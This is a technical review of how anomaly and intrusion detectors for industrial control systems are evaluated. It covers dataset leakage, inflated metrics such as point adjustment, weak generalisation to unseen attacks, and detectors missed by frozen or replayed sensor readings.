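Each dataset covers a narrow range of behaviour. Kampourakis and colleagues labelled each attack window with its dominant property, or "none" if all five properties were weak, and used the entropy of the labels to measure their variety. An even mix of the six labels would have an entropy of 1.79. The entropy was 0.34 for SWaT, 0.33 for HAI and 0.80 for WADI.

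They then trained a random forest on each dataset, first to separate attack windows from normal ones and then to name the dominant property as well. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores of all classes, each weighted equally.

| Dataset | Attack or normal | Dominant property |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85.44% | 37.84% |
| WADI | 85.21% | 42.92% |
| HAI | 76.67% | 58.01% |

The second column measures how well the forest names the property, not how many attacks it misses. Naming the property is a harder task, and a class with a handful of windows counts as much as one with thousands. Kampourakis and colleagues warn that the drop does not prove that ordinary scores hide failures. The drop does show that a forest can separate attacks from normal operation fairly well while confusing a slow drift with a sudden jump. Operators need to know which one occurred, because a slammed valve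 may call for an immediate shutdown and a drifting sensor for recalibration.

### Neighbouring seconds on both sides of a split

Supervised detectors need attacks in both the training and the test data, so researchers usually have to divide a recording themselves. According to Lamberts and colleagues, Perez and colleagues shuffled all the gas-pipeline messages at random before dividing them into training, validation and test sets. Because the attacks repeat, the random forest's training set probably contained every attack type. When Kus and colleagues tested attack types absent from training, detection of some fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

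Random splits are even more generous with process data, because consecutive rows are nearly identical. Suppose 70% of the one-second rows go into training at random. The chance that both neighbours of a test row also land in the test set is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

so 91% of test rows have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A program that copied the label of the most similar training row would get nearly everything right, apart from the edges of each attack, without learning anything about the plant.

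In *Ti-iLSTM*, Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026) split rows from a 2019 SWaT recording 70:30, with the same share of anomalies in each part. Such a split normally draws rows at random. Their small neural network, which can run on a PLC, reached an F1 score of 0.98.

The labels make this score even harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues computed their own labels from three rules instead of using the recorded attack labels. They labelled a row anomalous if a pump ran while the tank level stayed constant, if a valve was open but the flow was near zero, or if an actuator changed state and the related sensor did not respond. The tank level, valve position and flow are also among the network's ten inputs, so the network can score well by reproducing rules that a PLC could run directly.

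The network also scored 0.96 on WADI, which is better evidence because the training data included no WADI rows. But about 60% of the WADI rows are labeled anomalous, so a program that always raised an alarm would score 0.75.

Duplicate records can cause the same problem as neighbouring windows. The normal data that Bommireddy and colleagues list add up to 1,387,098 seconds, but SWaT has only about 892,000 normal records. The surplus is close to the length of the normal week, so their files may contain that week twice. If so, some test windows may be copies of training windows.

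### Addresses and other header fields

The inputs to Perez and colleagues' random forest included each message's source and destination. If researchers launch every attack from one laptop, a detector can identify the attacks by that laptop's address alone. It may then fail when an adversary uses another machine.

The most detailed recent measurements come from outside industry. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, examined 19 public datasets of encrypted traffic, in which programs try to recognise applications, VPN traffic or malware. They computed how closely each field in a packet matches the label, using a statistic that is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. High scores only identify suspects, because a useful field also matches the label. They then sorted the suspects into three kinds:

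- **Identifiers** such as network addresses, port numbers and server names can give away the label directly.
- **Absolute values** such as timestamps and sequence numbers depend on when a machine or connection started. The differences between them can still be meaningful.
- **Fields unrelated to the task** include checksums and the TCP window size, which is how much data a machine is willing to receive.

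Wang and colleagues tested whether a large pre-trained network and a decision tree relied on these fields by blanking or randomising them in six datasets. Removing addresses and ports lowered both models' accuracy on all six. With those fields set to zero, the network's accuracy fell from 39.1% to 28.7% on ransomware families and from 88.5% to 83.1% on one VPN dataset, but by less than three percentage points on the other four. Removing other fields had less consistent effects, and removing server names sometimes improved accuracy. Addresses and ports were therefore a reliable shortcut, but the models could do nearly as well without them on most of the datasets.

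Recording conditions can affect features such as window size. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same applications on a stable, fast network and on a slow one that lost packets. The distributions of window size differed by 2.36 on a measure where 0 means identical, while those of packet length differed by only about 0.05. A classifier that learned window sizes on the fast network would therefore have learned partly from that network's conditions.

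Wang and colleagues do not recommend removing all such fields, and they mention industrial sites with a fixed layout as a possible exception. The exception makes sense because the same few machines in a plant may exchange messages for years. But an adversary who has taken over an engineer's workstation also has a familiar address, so the address is weak evidence that a message is legitimate.

### Variables that always move together

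Controllers create another difficulty, even in a perfectly labelled recording. Suppose a PLC always starts a pump and opens the valve behind it at the same moment. Let $p$ be 1 when the pump runs and $v$ be 1 when the valve is open, and suppose that the flow $F$ is 2.4 cubic metres an hour when both are 1 and zero when both are 0. Then every model of the form

$$F = ap + bv, \qquad a + b = 2.4$$

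fits the recording perfectly. Now an adversary closes the valve while the pump keeps running, and the flow drops to zero. A model with $a = 2.4$ and $b = 0$ expects a flow of 2.4 and produces a large residual. One with $a = 0$ and $b = 2.4$ expects no flow, so there is no alarm, although the pump is pushing against a closed valve. More recordings of normal operation cannot show which model is better, because $p$ and $v$ never differ in them.

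Real recordings have a lot of this redundancy. When Joshi and colleagues removed every SWaT variable whose correlation with another exceeded 0.9 in absolute value, about 20 of the 51 remained. The filter makes the network smaller, but the detector can no longer notice when two such variables disagree. Actuators also seldom change state. The switching score was zero in at least three quarters of the windows that Kampourakis and colleagues cut from SWaT and HAI, so a detector gets few chances to learn what each pump or valve does.

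A rule learned from such data may describe the controller's settings instead of the physics. Lamberts and colleagues give the example of a rule that the water level is below its maximum whenever the inlet valve is open. The rule holds only because the PLC closes the valve in time, since water can physically flow into a full tank. It may produce false alarms as soon as an engineer raises the level at which the valve closes.

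### One long attack can decide the score

Lamberts and colleagues found 186 different metrics in the 609 papers they surveyed. Metrics that treat every sample separately, such as precision and recall, made up 89.8% of all uses. Only 16 papers used the newer metrics that take account of how alarms and attacks line up in time. The survey also found that:

- 509 papers tested on a single dataset, and the average was 1.3
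- only seven papers combined public datasets from two different origins
- 157 papers gave no quantitative result at all
- at least a fifth of the 265 papers that reported recall gave no figure that depends on normal samples, so a program that always raised an alarm would have looked perfect

Scoring each second separately gives long attacks more weight. A detector that flagged only SWaT's 598-minute attack, from start to finish, would miss 35 of the 36 attacks but still have 100% precision, 65.7% recall and an F1 score of 0.79.

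Published results are close to this. Bommireddy and colleagues list three well-known neural networks scored in this way on SWaT:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-VAE | 96.24% | 59.91% | 0.74 |
| MAD-GAN | 98.97% | 63.74% | 0.77 |
| GDN | 99.35% | 68.12% | 0.81 |

The totals alone do not prove that these detectors mostly caught the one long attack, but *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) plots the anomaly scores of two other detectors trained without attack labels, LSTM and M2N2, across the whole SWaT sequence. Both scores stay near zero most of the time and rise noticeably only during the long attack, so the detectors miss most of the other attacks. Later in the sequence, a small neural network and an ensemble of decision trees, both trained with attack labels, caught an attack that LSTM and M2N2 missed.

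### Point adjustment

An operator may need only one alarm per attack, so penalising a detector for every second it does not flag can seem unfair. Xu and colleagues introduced point adjustment in 2018 to address this. If a detector flags any moment of an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected before precision and recall are computed.

Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random anomaly scores can match the best published detectors under this rule. To see why, suppose that every attack lasts $L = 600$ seconds, attacks fill $r = 12.14\%$ of the data, and a detector flags $q = 1\%$ of seconds at random. Without adjustment, its recall is 1%. Its precision is 12.14%, because a random flag lands in an attack that often. With adjustment, it misses an attack only if all 600 seconds escape, so recall becomes

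$$R = 1 - (1-q)^L = 1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 99.8\%$$

and precision becomes

$$P = \frac{rR}{rR + (1-r)q} \approx \frac{0.1211}{0.1211 + 0.0088} \approx 93.2\%$$

Precision rises because one lucky flag in an attack counts as 600 true positives, while a flag in normal operation counts as one false positive. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) describes a version of the scoring rule that removes this imbalance by counting each attack once, whatever its length.

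| Scoring rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second counts separately | 12.1% | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| Point adjustment | 93.2% | 99.8% | 0.96 |
| Each attack counts once | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0.04 |

On a day without attacks, this detector would flag

$$0.01 \times 86{,}400 = 864$$

seconds. Because the flags are random, they would be scattered through the day, one every 100 seconds on average. Merging neighbouring flags into a single alarm would barely reduce the number. An F1 score of 0.96 therefore describes a detector that no operator could use.

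The inflation grows with the length of the attacks. If they lasted 60 seconds instead of 600, the same random detector would score 0.59 after adjustment. SWaT's attacks last many minutes, so scores on it are especially vulnerable to inflation.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) lists several attempts to fix the rule. One gives credit only if the detector flags the attack within its first $k$ seconds. With $k = 60$, the random detector would still score 0.59 on the long attacks. Another requires the detector to flag at least a certain percentage of the attack. With a minimum of 5%, or 30 seconds of a 600-second attack, the random detector would almost never get credit, because it flags only about six seconds.

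### Deep networks and trivial baselines

Doubts about progress in this field predate the criticism of point adjustment. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular datasets from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. They found that most of the individual recordings had at least one of four flaws, and concluded that much of the apparent progress might be an illusion. They published a new archive of test data to replace these datasets. A year later, Kim and colleagues found that an untrained network with random weights could match published detectors even without point adjustment.

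Untrained networks can do this because many anomalies involve unusually large values. A network with random weights reconstructs its input badly, so its error mostly reflects the size of the input. An attack that pushes a reading far out of range therefore produces a large error.

Sarfraz and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, tested similar baselines on SWaT, WADI and SMD, a dataset from computer servers. The best was principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method much older than deep learning. It finds the few directions in which normal data vary most, rebuilds each reading from those directions alone and uses the error as the anomaly score. PCA did better than the deep networks on all three datasets, both when each second was scored separately and when the score took account of whole attacks. Two cruder methods often came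 close. One scored each reading by its distance to the nearest training sample, and the other by its overall size, which does not show whether the sensors agree.

A deep network might still have learned more about the plant than PCA did, but these tests would not show it. The comparison also does not prove that PCA uses a shortcut, because its main directions capture linear relations between sensors, some of which may come from the physics. The baseline that uses only overall size is more worrying, because a method that ignores all relations between readings should not be competitive on a test of whether a detector understands a process.

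### What papers do in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers are more careful, at least about point adjustment. *PaAno* (2026), which proposes a general time-series detector, does not use point adjustment and includes four measures that do not depend on a threshold. It also uses TSB-AD, a benchmark that corrects inconsistent labels and avoids unrealistic patterns, such as anomalies that always come at the end of a recording.

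Bommireddy and colleagues also reject point adjustment, but they still have to compare their detector with older results. Their SWaT table contains numbers from three protocols, and two detectors appear under two of them. DAGMM has an F1 score of 0.39 without point adjustment and 0.70 with it, while LSTM-VAE scores 0.74 and 0.82, respectively. The two protocols also set their thresholds differently, so adjustment may not explain the whole gap. Bommireddy and colleagues acknowledge that a difference of a few points between two methods may come from the protocol alone.

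In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether the replacements for point adjustment are any better by feeding random scores to 12 metrics on six benchmarks. Point adjustment gave the random scores an F1 score of 0.89 on synthetic data. Lyu then counted how often random scores reached at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors. The main test used an archive of 250 recordings. With a single random attempt, random scores reached that threshold on no more than 11% of recordings under any replacement metric. But researchers often run a detector several times and report the best run, so Lyu also took the best of 41 attempts.

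| Metric | What it rewards | One attempt | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | alarms close in time to an anomaly | 11% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | anomalies that score higher than normal samples | 4% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | high precision across all levels of recall | 2% | 8% |

Repeated random guessing barely raises the third metric, because anomalies filled only about 0.3% of a typical recording and the precision of random flags stays close to that share. Lyu recommends using metrics of this kind and reporting the number of runs. None of the six benchmarks comes from an industrial control system. On SWaT, random flags would have a precision of about 12%, so they would score higher even on this metric.

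A proposal from November 2026, *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, uses a correction for chance that is common in other branches of statistics:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{V - E}{V_{\max} - E}$$

where $V$ is the detector's score, $E$ the expected score of a random detector and $V_{\max}$ the score of a perfect one. In the example above, $E$ would be 0.96 under point adjustment, so a detector that scored 0.97 would end up with 0.25. The proposal applies the correction to a metric that gives partial credit for alarms near an anomaly, because widening the area that earns credit also raises the scores of random detectors.

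Researchers still have not agreed on a standard scoring rule. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it is still unclear which detection methods perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation. A better metric also cannot fix flaws in the data. If an address gives away every attack, or a test row has a near-copy in the training set, a detector that exploits this will score high under any of these rules.

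## Do detectors trained on labelled attacks recognise new attacks?

A random split of the gas-pipeline messages tests a supervised detector on attack types that are in its training data, but a plant may also face attacks that nobody has recorded. In 2022, Kus and colleagues removed attacks from the training data to test whether detectors could recognise attacks they had not been trained on.

Kus and colleagues used three published detectors: a random forest, a support vector machine (SVM) and a recurrent neural network. The SVM treats each message as a point in space and looks for a boundary between normal and attack points, while the recurrent network reads messages as a sequence. They divided the 274,628 messages, about 22% of them attacks, into five equal parts, trained the detectors on four, tested them on the fifth, and averaged the results over all five choices of test part.

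They changed this procedure in two ways:

- **All but one:** they removed one attack from the training data and moved all its messages to the test set.
- **Only one:** they trained on normal traffic and a single attack, and tested on everything else.

The researchers ran both designs on the seven attack categories and on the 35 individual attack types. With the individual types, each design required 175 training runs per detector. A detector that had learned how the pipeline normally behaves should still flag an attack missing from its training data.

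### Results by category

Leaving out a category mainly made the detectors worse at recognising that category. It barely affected precision and usually had little effect on how well they recognised the other categories.

| Category | Types | Recall when left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Simple false readings | 4 | down 16 to 52 percentage points |
| Complex false readings | 7 | 55.8% for the random forest, 39.6% for the SVM |
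| False commands to the pump or valve | 5 | from 90.3% to 6.3% for the recurrent network |
| False settings | 12 | from 97.8% to 2.2% for the random forest |
| Unusual function codes | 3 | 100% for the random forest, 99.9% for the recurrent network, 54.1% for the SVM |
| Denial of service | 1 | from over 90% to under 30% for the random forest and the recurrent network |
| Network scans | 3 | 28.4% for the SVM, smaller drops for the other two |

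A detector with a recall of 2.2% could still notice an attack, because an attack can involve many messages. If each message had an independent 2.2% chance of raising an alarm, 100 messages would have an 89% chance of raising at least one. But messages from the same attack tend to look alike, so a detector that misses one will probably miss most of the others.

### Three attacks with the same description

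The dataset's documentation describes three of the simple false-reading attacks in the same way, as random pressure values. Two of them send impossible pressures, such as 0 or $6.9 \times 10^{31}$, and all three detectors still caught these attacks without training on them. The third attack mostly sends values within the normal range, such as 7.52, and all three detectors had sharply lower recall for it without training on it.

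A decision tree can miss new attacks because training sets each threshold somewhere between the normal and attack examples. If every false pressure reading in training is absurdly high, a test for values above a million separates the false readings from the normal ones perfectly. The tree then classifies a false reading of 7.52 as normal. It has learned a range check, which is useful but can't show whether a reading within the range is true.

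Training in the other direction worked better. A random forest trained only on the in-range attack also caught many of the other false readings. Kus and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise false values inside the normal range also helps a detector recognise those outside it, but not the reverse.

The near-perfect result for unusual function codes has a similar explanation. A function code is the number in a Modbus message that specifies the action a device should perform. Some of the network scans also use codes that never occur in normal operation. When Kus and colleagues left the function-code category out of training, the scans were still in the training data, so a detector could have learned from them to treat unfamiliar codes as signs of an attack.

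### Do these detectors work like lists of signatures?

Traditional intrusion detection compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. Kus and colleagues conclude that their three detectors behave much more like signature-based detectors than like anomaly detectors.

The runs with only one attack in training support this. A random forest trained only on simple false readings caught 55.0% of the complex ones, and adding the other five categories to its training raised that only to 55.8%. False settings show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Training on one attack often helped with another that changed the same setting, but rarely with attacks on other settings. This explains why leaving out a single type from this category often did little harm, while leaving out all 12 did severe harm.

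The detectors are more accurately described as learning a boundary between normal traffic and the known attacks than as learning signatures. A literal signature for one function code would not match another, but the random forest recognised codes that were absent from its training data. The detectors catch a new attack that falls on the attack side of that boundary, but may miss one that differs from normal traffic in some other way.

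The SVM was 8 to 20 percentage points better than the other two detectors at catching false commands, false settings and denial of service when these were missing from the training data, but at least 9 points worse on the other four categories. Which attacks count as similar depends on the detector and often doesn't match the dataset's categories.

The table's recall for complex false readings probably overstates recall on truly new attacks, because the training data included similar attacks from other categories. By contrast, removing all the false settings was a severe test, because it took away a third of the attack types at once.

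The experiment also covers only one miniature pipeline and three detectors, none of them recent. To include more detectors, Kus and colleagues contacted the teams behind four others and received one reply, which was negative. They rebuilt those detectors themselves but could not reproduce the published results.

In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues kept the normal training data fixed and varied the number of attack messages. The random forest's recall was 98.7% with all 48,049 attack messages but about 44% with 5,000, even though training and test messages still came from the same attacks. Three examples were enough to detect an attack with an unusual function code, but recall for one that falsified sensor readings kept rising as they added examples. Wolsing and colleagues see this as evidence of overfitting. The finding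 supports the 2022 result, but not independently, because the teams overlap and the dataset is the same.

### Unseen attacks in power, water and office networks

Grid operators estimate the state of a power network from many measurements, which an adversary can falsify to mislead them. In *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) trained five detectors on a classical form of this attack in simulated grids. Four reached F1 scores of at least 0.989 on that attack but scored exactly 0 on false measurements generated by a neural network. The fifth, logistic regression, fell from 0.563 to 0.092.

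Results for water networks are more mixed. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated C-Town, the network used in BATADAL, and trained a logistic regression to sort abnormal events into cyberattacks, physical faults, harmless changes and sensor faults. Its macro F1 was between 0.887 and 0.934 on kinds of event that were in the training data. When they left the kind being tested out of the training data, it fell to between 0.227 and 0.259, about the level of guessing.

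Part of that collapse was unavoidable. Burst pipes were the only physical fault in the training data, so a classifier trained without them could not have learned to identify physical faults. But it also failed on rises in demand, even though the training data still included other harmless changes.

Mu and colleagues then kept all the training data and tested the classifier on entirely new kinds of event. Macro F1 averaged 0.69, which is much better than guessing. But in a set of events designed to resemble other causes, the classifier misclassified 21 of 50 attacks as harmless changes or sensor faults, compared with 2 of 50 in a set of familiar events.

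*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a small water-quality benchmark, found the same weakness as the random-pressure attacks. It measured the chance that an attack would score higher than normal data, where 0.5 is guessing. A random forest reached 0.883 on shifted readings it had not trained on, but only 0.455 when the shifted readings stayed within the normal range, and 0.359 on replayed readings. The evidence is thin because the benchmark has only 14 stretches of attack and some of its channels are just noise around a constant value, so a false reading within their normal range doesn't conflict with anything else in the data.

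More varied training may help. Manzoor, Khattar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Zero-Day Attacks in Digital Substations via In-Context Learning*, trained on five attack types from electrical substations and tested on four others. Every common classifier failed in at least one case, although they used a strict definition of failure that included any false alarm on normal data. They then built a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, that classifies each packet using recent ones as context. Simpler classifiers provisionally label those recent packets.

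The best version exceeded 90% accuracy on all four unseen attacks when the recent packets already included some from the attack, so it partly relied on the attack being under way. Accuracy also improved as Manzoor and colleagues created more artificial attacks by mixing the five known ones, up to 700 classes.

Ordinary computer networks offer larger datasets, though their traffic is less regular than a plant's. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) left six attack families out of training, one at a time, and set each detector to flag 1% of normal traffic. The random forest caught 76.2% of the unseen attacks on average, while three other supervised detectors caught between 22.8% and 40.2%. The results also depended heavily on chance. One neural network caught 88.2% of an unseen botnet's traffic in one training run and none in the other four, though the five runs differed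 only in their random starting point.

Detectors trained only on normal traffic did worse in the November study, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that normal-only detectors beat supervised ones on unseen attacks. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement. That paper compared how well detectors rank attacks above normal traffic across all thresholds, and how many false alarms they raise when they catch 95% of attacks. The two normal-only detectors in the November study also ranked traffic well, with scores of 0.88 and 0.90, but caught few attacks when limited to 1% false alarms.

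An attack type left out of training is also an imperfect stand-in for a new attack. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) reviewed 20 years of incidents involving previously unknown vulnerabilities and found that the vulnerabilities were new but what the attackers did afterwards was not. Some new attacks may therefore resemble those in a detector's training data, so tests that leave out a whole category could underestimate how well the detector would recognise new attacks.

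### Can a trained detector move to another plant?

A detection method can work at many sites even if a trained detector cannot. In *IPAL*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 industrial detectors and found no fundamental reason why most should be limited to one protocol or industry. This finding applies to methods that engineers train afresh at each site, which for a supervised detector means collecting labelled attacks again.

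Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested the cheaper option. They trained four small detectors on one industrial network and applied them unchanged to two others. F1 fell from about 0.97 to between 0.18 and 0.28 on one network, and to between 0.09 and 0.13 on the other. Attacks make up 7.3% of the traffic on the latter, so a program that always raised an alarm would score

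$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.073 \times 1}{0.073 + 1} \approx 0.14$$

None of the four detectors beat that.

Hakim and colleagues traced much of the problem to port numbers, which identify the programs at either end of a connection. They had tried to prevent this by replacing the exact numbers with four broad groups, but the detectors relied on the groups instead. For example, 40.5% of attack traffic in the training network had no destination port, compared with 0.42% and 0.09% in the other two networks. The network with the worst results also recorded no TCP flags, which show the stage of a connection, so the detectors lacked some of their usual inputs.

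Retraining on local data helped some detectors. With 14,805 labelled samples from one of the new networks, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. One of the neural networks did not improve.

Wang (2026), in *Medoid Prototype Alignment for Cross-Plant Unknown Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, trained detectors on either a gas system or a water-storage system and tested them on the other. Five ordinary classifiers averaged between 33% and 52% accuracy. A method that also used unlabelled data from the new plant to match the two plants' typical operating states averaged 84%. There were only four tests, and each changed both the plant and the attack, so they cannot show which change caused the ordinary classifiers to fail.

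A detector can miss a kind of attack it was trained on when the grid's layout changes. When Liu and colleagues switched power lines in or out, the F1 score of a detector that used raw measurements fell from 0.750 to 0. Training on up to ten layouts raised its score on new layouts only to about 0.5. Liu and colleagues also trained a detector on a single number, the total squared mismatch between the measurements and the grid's physical equations. It scored 0.995 on the original layout and 0.994 on the others. The false measurements contained less noise than real ones, so their total mismatch was unusually low on every layout. The detector therefore depends on false measurements being less noisy than real ones.

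Mu and colleagues also had some success with inputs that mean the same thing in every water network. Their classifier receives the results of consistency checks, such as whether a tank's level agrees with its inflow, scaled by what is normal for that network, rather than raw water levels or pressures. After training on C-Town, it reached a macro F1 of 0.839 on familiar kinds of event in a different simulated network with three tanks, and 0.602 in a much smaller network with one tank and one pump.

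## Do detectors trained on normal operation learn how the plant works?

A detector trained only on normal data does not need examples of attacks, but it may still learn patterns specific to one recording instead of how the plant behaves. One test is to give it readings that no working plant would produce and check whether it raises an alarm. Erba and Tippenhauer did this with four published process detectors, and three missed false readings that the researchers judged a human operator would easily spot.

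### Three properties of genuine readings

Erba and Tippenhauer first reviewed nine detectors and found that each checks at least one of three properties: whether readings taken at the same moment agree with each other, whether each reading changes over time in a way consistent with the process, and whether each sensor keeps its usual average, spread and noise.

The first two properties follow from the linear plant model that forecasting detectors use. All readings at one moment depend on the same state of the process, so they cannot vary independently. Each state also depends on the previous one, which limits how the readings can change from one step to the next.

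Erba's doctoral thesis, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), which extends this work, compares the sensors to cameras. If two cameras overlook the same square and one shows old footage, the pictures don't match. With only one camera, a sudden change in the daylight may still reveal the switch to old footage.

Erba and Tippenhauer tested the detectors on recordings with labelled attacks, replacing the readings during each attack with false ones. Some of the false readings were physically implausible because they stayed constant or varied at random. Others repeated readings from earlier normal operation. The table gives recall for each case.

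| Detector | Data it receives | Original attacks | Frozen | Noisy | Full repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | one SWaT level sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Mined rules | 43 BATADAL channels | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Autoregressive model | one BATADAL pressure sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Support vector machine | three simulated SWaT sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

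The full repeat is the least informative test. It consists of real normal readings that are consistent with each other, so a detector with no other input should flag them about as often as it flags normal operation. The autoregressive model, for example, flagged 0.46% of the repeated samples and 0.50% of the normal ones. The frozen and noisy readings are a better test of what a detector has learned because they don't match how the plant behaves.

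### Why three detectors missed implausible readings

PASAD, the distance-based detector by Aoudi and colleagues, worked here with runs of 5,000 readings, and so with 5,000 dimensions, but measured distance along only ten directions. A reading frozen at the sensor's usual average lands near the centre of the normal cluster. Random noise around that average does too, for a less obvious reason. Noise spreads evenly over all 5,000 dimensions, so the ten directions capture only about

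$$\frac{10}{5000} = 0.2\%$$

of its energy. Both signals brought the score during SWaT's long attack close to zero. Erba and Tippenhauer conclude that PASAD had learned how the data are distributed, and not how the process moves.

The second detector, by Feng and colleagues, mines rules from the normal recording. It describes each moment with simple statements, such as that a pump is on or that a level has barely changed, and looks for statements that regularly occur together. It raises an alarm when a rule's conditions hold but its conclusion does not. When every channel froze, no rule was broken. Readings often stay constant for a moment in normal operation, and rules about events apply only when an event occurs, so the detector had almost nothing to check.

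Noise triggered the rules, mostly through actuator states that did not fit the rest of the data. But recall fell to 0.05 in a variant with actuator states that never occurred in training, because no rule covered them. A simple list of permitted states would have caught them.

The rule detector's recall fell to 0.01 when only four of the 43 channels froze or repeated old values. These false readings should have been detectable because they would contradict the other channels, so the mined rules evidently covered few of the relations between sensors.

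The third detector, by Urbina and colleagues, predicts each pressure reading from the previous 20 and adds up the residuals. In its simplest form, such a running total is

$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} + |r_k| - b)$$

where $r_k$ is the residual and $b$ an allowance for ordinary noise. An alarm follows when $S_k$ passes a threshold. A frozen reading is very easy to predict, so its residual soon drops below the allowance and the total shrinks to zero. Strong noise was hard to predict and raised alarms, but with weaker noise recall fell as low as 0.005. The detector tests whether a reading is predictable, and a broken or falsified sensor can be more predictable than a working one.

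Erba and Tippenhauer had expected, based on the detectors' designs, that all three would detect implausible changes over time and that the rule detector would also detect disagreements between sensors. A method's description therefore does not reliably predict what it will detect.

### The detector that withstood the test

The exception was a support vector machine built by Chen and colleagues, which receives the readings of three sensors at one moment and again 100 time steps later. Frozen readings stand out if the process should have changed in between, and random readings stand out because they seldom form a combination that occurs in normal operation. Recall was still 0.96 when one of the three sensors repeated old values, and 0.77 when two did.

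Unlike the other three, this detector was trained on both normal and abnormal data. Chen and colleagues had produced the abnormal data by running altered control programs in a simulator. To test whether those examples explained the detector's resistance, Erba and Tippenhauer trained a version on normal data alone. It also had a recall of 1.00 on frozen and noisy readings, but its false-positive rate was 14%, compared with 4% for the original. The abnormal examples therefore reduced false alarms, even if they were not needed for resistance.

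The researchers then removed parts of the input and retrained the detector. They used two sets of frozen values, both typical of normal operation.

| Input | Original attacks | Frozen, first set | Frozen, second set | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sensors, two times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three sensors, one time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| One sensor, two times | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
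| One sensor, one time | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Without the second time point, the detector missed one set of frozen values entirely, probably because those values can occur together in normal operation. Without the other sensors, it missed both sets of frozen values and the noise. Agreement between sensors thus contributed more to the detector's resistance than change over time did, but the detector needed both.

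All four versions caught at least 99% of the original attack samples. A researcher with only the ordinary test data could not have identified the robust version, and might have chosen the single-sensor version because it is simpler.

### How firm are these results?

Erba and Tippenhauer reimplemented two of the detectors because the original code was not available. Their version of the rule detector did not reproduce the published results on SWaT and WADI, although it did comparably well on BATADAL. The original rules may have covered more relations between sensors.

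For PASAD, they had to read the threshold from a published graph. About half of the alarms on the original data were false at that threshold, so it may not be the best choice. But a different threshold would hardly have helped with the frozen and noisy readings, because the score fell almost to zero during the main attack.

Some detectors also caught few attacks to begin with. The autoregressive model caught only 28% of attack samples, even though Erba and Tippenhauer had picked the sensor on which it found the most attacks. Its fall to zero is still informative because the cause is clear from the formula, but the size of the drop means little.

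The support vector machine's success is equally hard to generalise. It was tested on three simulated sensors, and about half of the test samples were abnormal. A real plant has dozens of sensors with noise and drift, and many more normal but rare combinations of readings. The experiment supports comparing several sensors at several times, but it does not show that this algorithm would work at full scale.

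A missed signal also does not show which part of a detector failed. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) separates three possibilities: the model of normal operation may be out of date, the residuals may barely differ between attacks and normal data, or the scoring and alarm rules may fail to flag residuals that do differ. Only some of these failures mean that the model has not learned the process. For the frozen pressure reading, the residual disappeared, so better scoring could not have detected the attack.

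### One test for each property

Erba and Tippenhauer (2022), in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*, extended the work to six detectors, including three autoencoders. This time, they designed each false signal to violate one property of normal data. Repeating normal readings for only some sensors breaks the agreement between sensors. Repeating normal readings in shuffled order disrupts how they change over time but keeps their averages and spreads. Freezing the readings removes their normal variation.

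Erba's thesis gives the results for BATADAL. The last column gives the thesis's conclusion on whether each detector caught partial repeats, which cannot be tested on a detector that receives data from only one sensor.

| Detector | Original attacks | Shuffled | Frozen | Partial repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.00 | not applicable |
| PASAD | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.47 | not applicable |
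| Mined rules | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.00 | missed |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.00 | caught |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.003 | caught |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.003 | caught |

No detector passed all three tests. According to the thesis, the recurrent autoencoder passed two, but this is generous because shuffling the readings reduced its recall by about 40%.

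The autoencoders did learn something about the plant. In a related experiment on BATADAL, an autoencoder's recall rose from 0.60 to 0.94 when 25 of the 43 channels repeated old readings. The repeated channels contradicted the other 18, which made the attack easier to detect. The evidence from WADI is weaker, because recall rose when 30 of 82 channels repeated old readings but fell from 0.68 to 0.40 when only three did.

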